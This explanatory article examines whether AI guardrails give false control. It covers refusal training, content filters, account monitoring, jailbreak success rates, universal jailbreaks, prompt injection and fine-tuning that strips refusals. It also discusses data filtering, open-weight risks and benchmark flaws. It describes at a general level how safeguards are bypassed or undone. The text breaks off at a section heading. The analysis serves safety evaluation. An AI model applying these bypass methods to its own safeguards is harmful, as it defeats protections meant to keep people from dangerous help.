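# Do AI guardrails give a false sense of control? The limits of content filters and safety fine-tuning

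## What guardrails are and what the charge of false control claims

Guardrails are the measures companies use to stop a deployed language model from giving harmful help. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that reply to users' messages. Models learn chemistry and programming from this training text, and they also learn something about poisons and malware. So before releasing a model, companies train it further to decline harmful requests, which engineers call safety fine-tuning. They also add content filters, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen prompts and answers and block the ones they score as harmful. Finally, they monitor accounts for signs of misuse.

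People use the word "guardrail" loosely. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses "guardrail" only for the external filters and calls the trained behaviour "alignment". Others use "safeguard" for all of these protections. The broad sense is more useful because a person who wants harmful help has to get past all of them, and the critics criticize all of them too.

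Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have found ways around AI guardrails, and new gaps have appeared as companies closed old ones. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, called guardrails "more like suggestions than barriers". Critics who allege false control go further, arguing that guardrails often fail yet reassure companies, customers and governments into believing they control AI systems when they do not.

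### The path of a harmful request

Suppose a garden-supplies shop puts a chatbot on its website, using a model rented from a large AI company. A visitor asks the chatbot how to make mustard gas.

The shop has already given the model instructions in the system prompt, ordinary text that the software places before every conversation and that visitors usually cannot see. It might tell the model to discuss only garden products and to ignore harmful requests. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 era, cites research in which an instruction of this kind reduced harmful answers. The shop can rewrite the prompt in a minute, but nothing enforces it. The model receives the prompt as text in the same stream as the visitor's message, and how much weight it gives each depends on how the AI company trained it.

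OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out one such ranking, in which each instruction has a level of authority. A small set of hard rules binds everyone, so neither the shop nor the visitor has the authority to order help with a bomb. Users can override a larger set of defaults. For example, a user who asks the chatbot to mock him will generally get his wish, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. Because the model receives instructions and outside text in the same stream, prompt injection is also possible, in which outside text, such as a sentence planted in a web page, acts on the model as an instruction.

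The input filter comes next. It scores the visitor's message for harmfulness and blocks the answer if the score passes a cut-off. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists a warning or a blocked reply as the usual consequences on ChatGPT, with a ban in rare cases. The filter has only the words of the message to work with, and no amount of tuning can reveal what the visitor wants the answer for. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reported an example from Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, in which a student is writing a term paper on how viruses spread in a subway car and a terrorist is plotting an attack. The two might well type the same question.

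The AI company can retrain the input filter or move its cut-off, and customers can often adjust the filter too. All three cloud platforms in Unit 42's comparison let customers choose a sensitivity level and add their own lists of forbidden phrases. For example, if the filter keeps blocking shoppers' questions about weedkiller, a shop can lower the sensitivity without needing a decision from the AI company.

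A message that gets through reaches the fine-tuned model, which also has the system prompt and the conversation to work from. If the model refuses, it does so because training has made a refusal the most likely reply. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, along with the model's abilities in chemistry. On a hosted service, the AI company controls the parameters and can still treat users differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, so every user has the control that the AI company has on a hosted service. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told the New York Times that removing the refusals from such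 a model was very complicated a year earlier and that a person can now do it from a phone.

If the model starts to explain mustard gas, the output filter may cut it off mid-sentence, because it scores the reply as the model produces it. Early versions judged the reply alone. In Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get replies that looked innocent without the question. They replaced the separate filters with one that reads both sides of the exchange.

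All of this takes seconds and mostly concerns one conversation. Account monitoring is slower but draws on much more information. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag suspicious activity, and trained staff then read the conversation in context and consider the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it, or close the account and any others the same person holds. The user can appeal. When staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. This review adds human judgement and a chance to notice that a series of innocent-looking questions adds up to a plan. But the user may already have an answer by the time anyone reads the conversation, and the experts in The Star doubted that companies can monitor so much traffic or want to risk barring legitimate users.

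### How companies train a model to refuse

A model trained only on raw text has no policy for handling requests. If a user asks it for a poison, it continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely. Yung-Chen Tang describes the usual next steps in an explainer for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich. Engineers first assemble example conversations in which harmful requests get polite refusals and ordinary requests get useful replies. Training on these examples adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely.

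Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and people rank them by preference. Engineers commonly use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They fit it so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) estimates the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B, where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters mark down dangerous answers, which pushes the model towards refusing, but they also mark down over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one), which pushes it towards answering.

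Ranking answers by hand is slow, so companies also use written rules to train models. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model replaces many of the human raters and judges answers against a list of principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains the model to reason about the safety rules while it composes a reply.

These steps train the model on thousands of examples rather than installing a rule as a programmer would. Developers hope the resulting behaviour carries over to requests nobody wrote down. It does so imperfectly, so refusal is measured as a rate. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The steps change what the model tends to say, but they are not designed to delete what it learned about poisons.

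### How companies build a filter and set its threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic builds content filters. The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language document that lists forbidden kinds of content (how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals) and related kinds that are permitted (how to explain high-school chemistry). They then have a model without refusal training write questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and by imitating known attacks, and a further round of automated attacks adds more. The researchers mix in harmless queries and fine-tune language models on the combined data to act as the filters.

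The output filter has to work on unfinished answers. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses the t tokens so far to estimate p(t), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training penalises the gap between each estimate and the label on the finished answer. In use, the software stops the reply at the first token where p(t) exceeds a threshold.

A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering that threshold gives fewer false negatives but more false positives, and no setting eliminates both unless the filter separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. In one of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues chose the value at which the filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot exchanges. They fixed the tolerable false positive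 rate first and accepted whatever false negative rate resulted, because even a low false positive rate can block many exchanges. On a service with ten million exchanges a day (a round figure for illustration), 0.1% means ten thousand blocked daily.

Commercial filters can differ widely in how they trade missed attacks against false alarms. Unit 42 tested three platforms' filters before March 2025, with every setting at its strictest. One input filter blocked 114 of 123 malicious prompts, but also 131 of 1,000 harmless ones, 95 of which were questions about mathematics. Another blocked only one harmless prompt, but only 65 of the malicious ones. A buyer who knew only how many malicious prompts the first filter blocked, or only how many harmless prompts the second blocked, would be badly misled about that product.

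Filtering in two stages can ease the tradeoff between catching harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first check that uses little compute to monitor the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a stronger filter. The first check can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to the second filter rather than a refusal. Over a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The earlier version had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

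### What counts as a breach

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its guardrails are meant to block. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attempts in a test that get the forbidden help. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research paper, reports that 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model with only its safety training and 4.4% of the time after filters were added.

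A low average success rate for attacks on a list of test prompts can hide the most serious failure, a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define this as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields detailed, specific answers. Anyone who has one effectively has the model without its guardrails. A system could limit attacks to a 4.4% success rate on a test list and still have a universal jailbreak, either among the successful attacks or outside the list. An attacker with a long project would find that one jailbreak more useful than a hundred tricks that each work once.

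The same rate also means different things for different users. Accidental users intend no harm but raise a dangerous topic unwittingly or ask in distress, and a refusal that points them towards help may be enough. A casual user asks outright, perhaps tries a trick from a forum, and gives up. A determined user has time and some skill, and keeps changing approach. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, a single attempt would nearly always fail, but the chance of at least one success would be about half over 16 attempts and nearly nine in ten over 50. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that has failed tends to fail again, a good attacker learns from failure, and account monitoring may end the series early. Still, the calculation shows how one filter can be close to sufficient for the casual user and little more than a delay for the determined one. Matt Fredrikson,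 a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs the security company Gray Swan AI, told the New York Times that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

### Three claims inside the charge

People who say guardrails give a false sense of control usually make one of three claims, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

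One claim is that guardrails stop less than their makers intend. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reported that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, drew attack plans from each of four public chatbots in a covert test. Kevin Walsh of the office then said the chatbots were "not fully in the control of the companies" running them. Testers can settle this claim about performance by attacking the systems, provided that they adapt to each defence as a real attacker would, rather than only replaying a fixed list of prompts that the company may have trained against.

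A different claim is that people mistake a refusal for an inability. The mistake is easy to make because chatbots tend to say they "cannot" help when they decline a request. A refusal only shows how the model responded to that phrasing on that occasion. If the model still has the ability, safety depends on the guardrail holding every time and on nobody obtaining the model's parameters. Attack success rates are only indirect evidence of whether the ability remains. More direct evidence comes from experiments on what fine-tuning changes inside a model and measurements of how capable the model is once the refusals are gone.

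Another part of the charge is that people trust guardrails more than the tests warrant. Successful jailbreaks alone, however many, cannot prove this, because a buyer may already expect a filter to fail one time in twenty and plan accordingly. The evidence has to come from surveys, contracts, and the precautions that users and officials take or skip.

The companies' own technical documents don't promise control. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rulebook for model behaviour, states that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and Anthropic told the Government Accountability Office that it assumes an attacker can defeat any single protection. Any misplaced trust must arise later, perhaps when someone sells the product. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, imagines a head of security who watches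 a vendor break his company's chatbot and then buys the vendor's guardrail on the assurance that it catches almost all attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) warns of a "false sense of security". But Schulhoff invented the buyer for his argument, and Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, so neither source is strong evidence of how many people overtrust guardrails.

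### The case for a barrier that people can beat

Defenders of guardrails can grant that every guardrail fails against somebody. Door locks do too, but people still fit them because most intruders can't pick a lock, and a neighbour may notice one who tries. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* applies this comparison to chatbots. It describes the guardrail as a weak first lock and argues that how much the weakness matters depends on the defences behind it. Somebody with a recipe for a chemical weapon, for example, still has to get the ingredients and make the weapon without poisoning himself or attracting the police.

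Some measurements support the idea that guardrails make misuse harder. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks that still get past its filters take far more effort to discover. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguise techniques to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Sharma and colleagues worry most about a non-expert who wants to carry out an expert's project. In their analysis, such a person needs reliable answers, because he cannot check them himself, and detailed answers to the vast majority of his questions. A chatbot that only occasionally gives him harmful information, and makes mistakes when it does, may not help him enough to finish the project.

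Adding layers of safeguards can make a system harder to attack. Sharma and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each slice has holes and safety comes from stacking slices whose holes don't line up. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that bypassing one layer "doesn't bypass the others". How true that is depends on how independent the layers are. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but the second layer adds no protection against a disguise that fools both. A filter and a model trained to refuse harmful requests could easily miss the same attacks if they learned from similar examples.

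The comparison with locks has its own limits. A burglar has to pick every lock in person, but someone who finds a jailbreak can post the text for everyone to use or, as The Star reports, keep it quiet so that the company doesn't close the gap. Companies also leave some gaps open on purpose. In the spring of 2026, the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a pretext that got Claude to attack a computer network, and it still worked weeks later. Blocking it might have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

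The size of the possible harm matters as well. A guardrail that stops nine in ten fraudsters prevents a great deal of fraud. With a biological weapon, as Clifford pointed out, a single case of misuse could eventually be catastrophic, so anyone relying on guardrails to make misuse harder has to show how much harder they make it, and for whom. A safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) would have to spell this out. The lock comparison hardly works for an open-weight model, because an attacker has a copy of the model and can remove its guardrails.

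## Experiments on what safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

To find out whether a model could answer the questions it refuses, researchers weaken or remove the refusals and test it again. If it now answers well, and nobody has taught it the material in the meantime, it already had the knowledge.

By that test, safety fine-tuning seems to leave most dangerous abilities intact. Evidence for this has built up since 2023 from studies of jailbreaks, retraining and models' internal workings. The main exception is models whose developers kept dangerous material out of the original training text.

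### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work on safety-trained models. One, which they called competing objectives, is that training rewards a model for being both helpful and harmless. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, for instance by presenting a harmful request as teaching material, so that the model's tendency to help outweighs its tendency to refuse.

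A toy formula illustrates the problem, though no real model contains one. Suppose training has taught the model to estimate how helpful an answer would be, h, and how dangerous, d, and to answer whenever h is greater than λd, where λ is the weight that developers put on safety. Both estimates depend on the prompt, so an attacker can influence them through what he writes, even though he can't change λ or the answer's effects in the world. Developers can respond by raising λ, but the model then also starts refusing the student with the term paper.

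The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers less than the model can do. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, but its safety behaviour from a much smaller set of examples. It is therefore bound to understand some requests well that resemble nothing in its safety training, such as requests in a language that the safety examples barely include. More safety data helps, but each new ability adds kinds of requests that the data has to cover.

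Both explanations are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that support mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the pair a prominent hypothesis and saying that the reasons for particular failures are still insufficiently understood. That caution seems right, because researchers can usually explain a successful jailbreak either way after the fact. The two ideas have therefore been more useful for describing failures than as a tested theory. Both assume that the model could have answered all along, and later researchers tested that assumption more directly.

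### The opening words of an answer

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in an answer safety training has its effect. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it gives a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product of many smaller probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with versions that had not had the training, and found that the two differed mainly in the probabilities they gave to the first few words of a harmful answer. Further into the answer, both versions gave similar probabilities to the next word, although safety training could in principle change the probability of every word.

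This protects better than it sounds, because a reply in ordinary writing that opens with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to give the recipe. A model that starts a refusal will therefore usually finish it, with or without safety training. The same tendency also helps attackers, because if an answer opens without a refusal, little in the later factors pulls it back, and the model continues with whatever it learned from its training text.

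The shallowness seems to be more a result of how companies trained models in those years than something inevitable. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, which made it harder to break with some common attacks. Output filters like Anthropic's address the same weakness from outside the model by scoring the whole answer, token by token, but neither method removes the harmful knowledge from the model.

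Researchers who study the internal activity of models have found that, in many chat models, refusal depends on a small part of the internal state that is largely separate from what the model knows.

### How further training wears refusals away

Many companies fine-tune a finished model again on their own material. The garden-supplies shop might use a few thousand old customer emails to get the tone right. This training can also affect how the model responds to requests about chemical weapons, which the shop would not expect.

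*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reported that training on a small number of harmful examples removed most of the refusals of two leading models of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, but by less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments by other groups in which harmless retraining also undid safeguards. This probably happens because new examples of helpful replies reward the model for starting to help and never for declining. If refusal depends on the first few words of a reply, a small change in how the model begins its replies can weaken refusal considerably.

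In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported using a training method in reverse that developers normally use to make models safer, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt*. The models gradually stopped refusing harmful requests, and training on a single prompt could be enough to shift a model's behaviour. The researchers added that such shifts can happen "without harming model utility". Jailbreaks often do harm it, as the fall in Claude Opus 4's science scores showed, but someone who can retrain the model can avoid that loss.

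The Microsoft team said the risk arises after release, when someone adapts a model or sets out to break it, and that they were not calling today's systems ineffective. People typing into a chat window can't retrain the model, so the ones with reason to worry are those who customise models. The researchers advised them to run safety tests alongside the usual performance benchmarks whenever they fine-tune. If a shop tested its chatbot only before training it on the emails, those tests don't cover the fine-tuned version.

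None of this yet proves that the old ability was still intact, because a model trained on harmful examples might be learning from them. O'Brien and colleagues found strong evidence against that explanation when they tested circuit breaking, a stronger defence than ordinary refusal training. Circuit breaking alters a model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when a harmful topic comes up. Under plain questioning, the protected model does badly on biology related to weapons, as though it had never been trained on the subject. The researchers then trained it further on general encyclopedia text, chosen because it was unrelated to the subject, and the protection rapidly stopped working. That text could hardly have taught the model the answers, so the model must have retained them.

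Training a model only to refuse probably leaves its knowledge recoverable, since even a method designed to scramble that knowledge does. Jain and colleagues, whom the paper quotes, similarly concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which gives the illusion of a deeper change. Developers have tried to build wrappers that resist removal, but O'Brien and colleagues report that others could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of retraining (rounds of adjustment to the parameters), which is a very small amount.

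### The same abilities with and without guardrails

Companies now sell products that rely on the difference between what a model refuses to do and what it can do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, so when one declines a request that the other answers, it can't be because it knows less. Anthropic relies on the safeguards and on controlling who gets which version.

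The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has measured how capable a model can be behind its safeguards. In December 2026 it published the results of Zero Energy, a test that took five months to build and simulates a company network with layered protections. Earlier simulations of this type contained a route planted for the attacker to find, but this one did not. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

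Two models gained administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research, with no human help, as the test required. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

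The tested versions lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have, so Zero Energy measured only ability, not how often someone could get past those guardrails. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past them first, and AISI lists this among the remaining barriers between its result and real attacks.

The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and one important defence was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Because of a configuration error, the models also started further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended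 organisation or evade a capable security team. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh also thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

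In OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra let through only about a fifth as many requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol couldn't solve it at all. The tests used different tasks, so their results can't be directly combined, but a few requests let through by a very capable model could easily do more damage than many let through by a mediocre one. The refusal rate can therefore improve from one model to the next while the consequences of a failure get worse, and only a test with the guardrails off reveals the second change.

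### Why open-weight models are the hard case

A company that hosts a model can at least monitor attempts to make it do things it is able to do but trained to refuse. With an open-weight model, users can remove the guardrails and use whatever abilities the model has. The developer also cannot recall a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, because other people already have copies. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

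People still have good reasons to want such models. They can run the models without sending data to a provider, adapt them to their own needs, pay less, and rely on a system that no company can change or withdraw. AISI accepts that governments have to weigh these benefits against the risk.

The risk matters more as downloadable models become more capable, and they have been catching up with the best closed models. In July 2026, in its first public estimate of the gap in cyber skills, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On a set of 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The gap was wider, around seven months, on simulated attacks against whole networks, which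 require long sequences of steps. AISI considers that figure weaker evidence because it is based on fewer scenarios.

Haigh made the most recent estimate in December. He cited AISI reporting that open-weight releases lag by four to six months, and concluded that cyber abilities comparable to Astra's "will likely become available in open models during 2027". If he is right, Astra's guardrails keep these abilities from most people for some months, until the release of a comparable open model whose guardrails users can remove.

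There is some reason to doubt this extrapolation. The next catch-up may take more or less time than the lag measured on past models, and AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sharp jumps that closed models had made that spring. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks. However, AISI did little to tune the open-weight models for its tests and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

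Guardrails on a closed model may also do less than expected to keep its abilities from spreading. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* summarises an experiment in which researchers retrained open-weight models on harmless answers from guarded frontier models. The retraining closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. Because the answers were harmless, a filter that blocks harmful answers would not have stopped them.

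RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. This is only mildly reassuring, because the companies that run closed models can see misuse and publish reports about it, while nobody can monitor how an open-weight model is used on a private computer. The record would therefore lean towards closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally.

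### Leaving the dangerous material out of the training text

If safety fine-tuning can always be undone, the alternative is to keep the model from learning harmful knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this for biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the text, so any difference between them can be attributed to the filtering. This design is unusual because training from scratch is expensive.

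The full version of the filter had two stages. A program first searched more than 400 million documents for terms that are common in papers on dangerous pathogens and rare elsewhere. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two such terms and were kept. A small classifier then checked whether the rest were really about the subject, so that harmless documents such as hygiene leaflets wouldn't be removed. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, 8.42% of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

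To see what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for more dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

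On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning stayed about the same. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the work, reports a slight loss of general knowledge under the strictest filter and describes as surprising how little difference it made to remove about a tenth of the training data. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering.

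Retraining affected the two methods differently. When the researchers repeated the encyclopedia experiment on the filtered models, the models recovered no knowledge of the missing subject, as one would expect if they had never learned it. The researchers then tried to teach the subject directly, with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. They had withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2026, at the machine-learning conference ICLR, with the same main results.

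EleutherAI's researchers call 10,000 training steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and somebody who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage many thousands. The researchers hope that a shortage of good training material will hold attackers back. Their test questions and the collection of papers behind them cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection about real weapons would be harder to assemble. EleutherAI therefore claims resistance, not robustness. The method is meant to hinder attackers who are short of data, and it would not stop a well-funded laboratory with its own experts.

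### What filtering cannot do

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models were close to guessing without the summary, but came near the unfiltered model's score when the prompt included it. This weakness matters in practice because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Circuit breaking protects against it fairly well, because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking resisted most attacks better than either method did alone, but both methods and their combination failed when the attacker retrained the model and also supplied the text.

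This weakness may be less serious than it looks. If a chatbot's search tool can find dangerous information, the user could have found it too, as the researchers point out, so the chatbot adds little. This argument is strongest for plain facts. It is weaker when the information is hard to understand, because a general-purpose model that explains a technical paper well is helping the user even if it was never trained on the subject.

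Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other groups have removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to comply with bad requests can arise from almost any text. They also trained their models on false information about biological threats, but this did not improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

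It is also unclear whether these results hold at larger scale. The experimental models were small and not very capable, had not been trained as chatbots, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. Several companies have mentioned filtering the training data of their leading models, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A buyer therefore doesn't learn much from being told that a model's training data was filtered for dangerous material. Encouragingly, AISI noted in August 2025 that Anthropic had also reduced harmful capabilities by filtering while keeping useful ones, and later researchers reported better results from filtering individual tokens than whole documents.

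The evidence is less encouraging for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than prose. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight biological model, excluded the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that retraining could in some cases rapidly restore the excluded knowledge. Some of that knowledge may already have been in the model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, an account of the same study, explains that harmful knowledge can persist in a model's internal layers even when the dangerous sequences are left out of training, presumably because related organisms have a lot in common. AISI's findings in October 2026 were more favourable but compatible. It tested filtering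 in protein models and judged it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

These results fit the idea that much of the protection comes from the shortage of data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* observes that anyone can retrain an open-weight model on the missing sequences if those sequences are public, so filtering delays or deters adversaries but does not block them. Until now, retraining has taken time and skill, which is a real obstacle for some people, but coding assistants may reduce it.

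Hacking skills would be even harder to remove by filtering training data. In Zero Energy, the Astra models drew on their understanding of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Customers pay for much the same skills in a programming assistant, so it is hard to see which part of the training data a developer would have to remove.

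## Benchmark tests of filters and refusals

Refusal training leaves most dangerous abilities in place, so the safety of a hosted model depends on how reliably its guardrails work. Companies and buyers usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with an agreed way of scoring the results. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, and they let a buyer compare filters on the same prompts. But they can overstate or understate how well guardrails work. A filter that scores very well on a published test may miss most of the attacks people write the following week, and an attack that counts as a success may have produced instructions that don't work.

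### How a benchmark produces a score

A tester collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, sends each to the guardrail and records what happens. HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely adopted test of its kind. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard.

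Scoring a filter is fairly simple, because it returns either a verdict or a score that the tester compares with a threshold. A chat model's replies have to be judged by a person or, often, by another language model. One judge might count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, while another counts only replies that would really help with the harmful task, so the same replies can produce very different success rates.

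The tester can then work out two error rates:

false negative rate = harmful prompts let through ÷ all harmful prompts

false positive rate = harmless prompts blocked ÷ all harmless prompts

Neither rate means much without the other, so some testers combine them into a single figure, accuracy, which is the share of all prompts that the filter handled correctly. But accuracy depends heavily on what share of the test prompts were harmful.

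*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available filter models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and others on 1,445 prompts, of which 935 were harmful. A program that blocked every prompt would have been 65% accurate on this set, more accurate than seven of the ten filters. The smaller of Meta's two Llama Guard 3 models had higher overall accuracy than the larger (59.9% compared with 48.4%), and Young suggests that bigger filters may not be better at this task. But the smaller model handled only 64.1% of the harmless prompts correctly, compared with 97.3% for the larger one. On a real service, where nearly all prompts are harmless, the larger model would be far more accurate, although it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the test.

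Scores also depend on how the tester sets up the filter. Many filters are language models that need a written instruction to classify the prompt. When Young tried seven versions of this instruction on identical prompts, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one percentage point. In 13.6% of its responses, NVIDIA's filter answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, and one of IBM's did so in 11.1%. Users don't normally see what a filter writes, so the main danger is probably that the surrounding software will treat a missing verdict as approval and let the prompt through.

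A test of an output filter should count only the cases in which the model actually wrote something harmful. When Unit 42 switched off the input filters of three cloud platforms and sent them 123 malicious prompts, the output filters blocked two replies on one platform, one on another and none on the third. These low counts don't show how well the filters work, because the underlying model had refused many of the prompts itself, and those refusals contained nothing harmful to block.

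### The fall from familiar prompts to new ones

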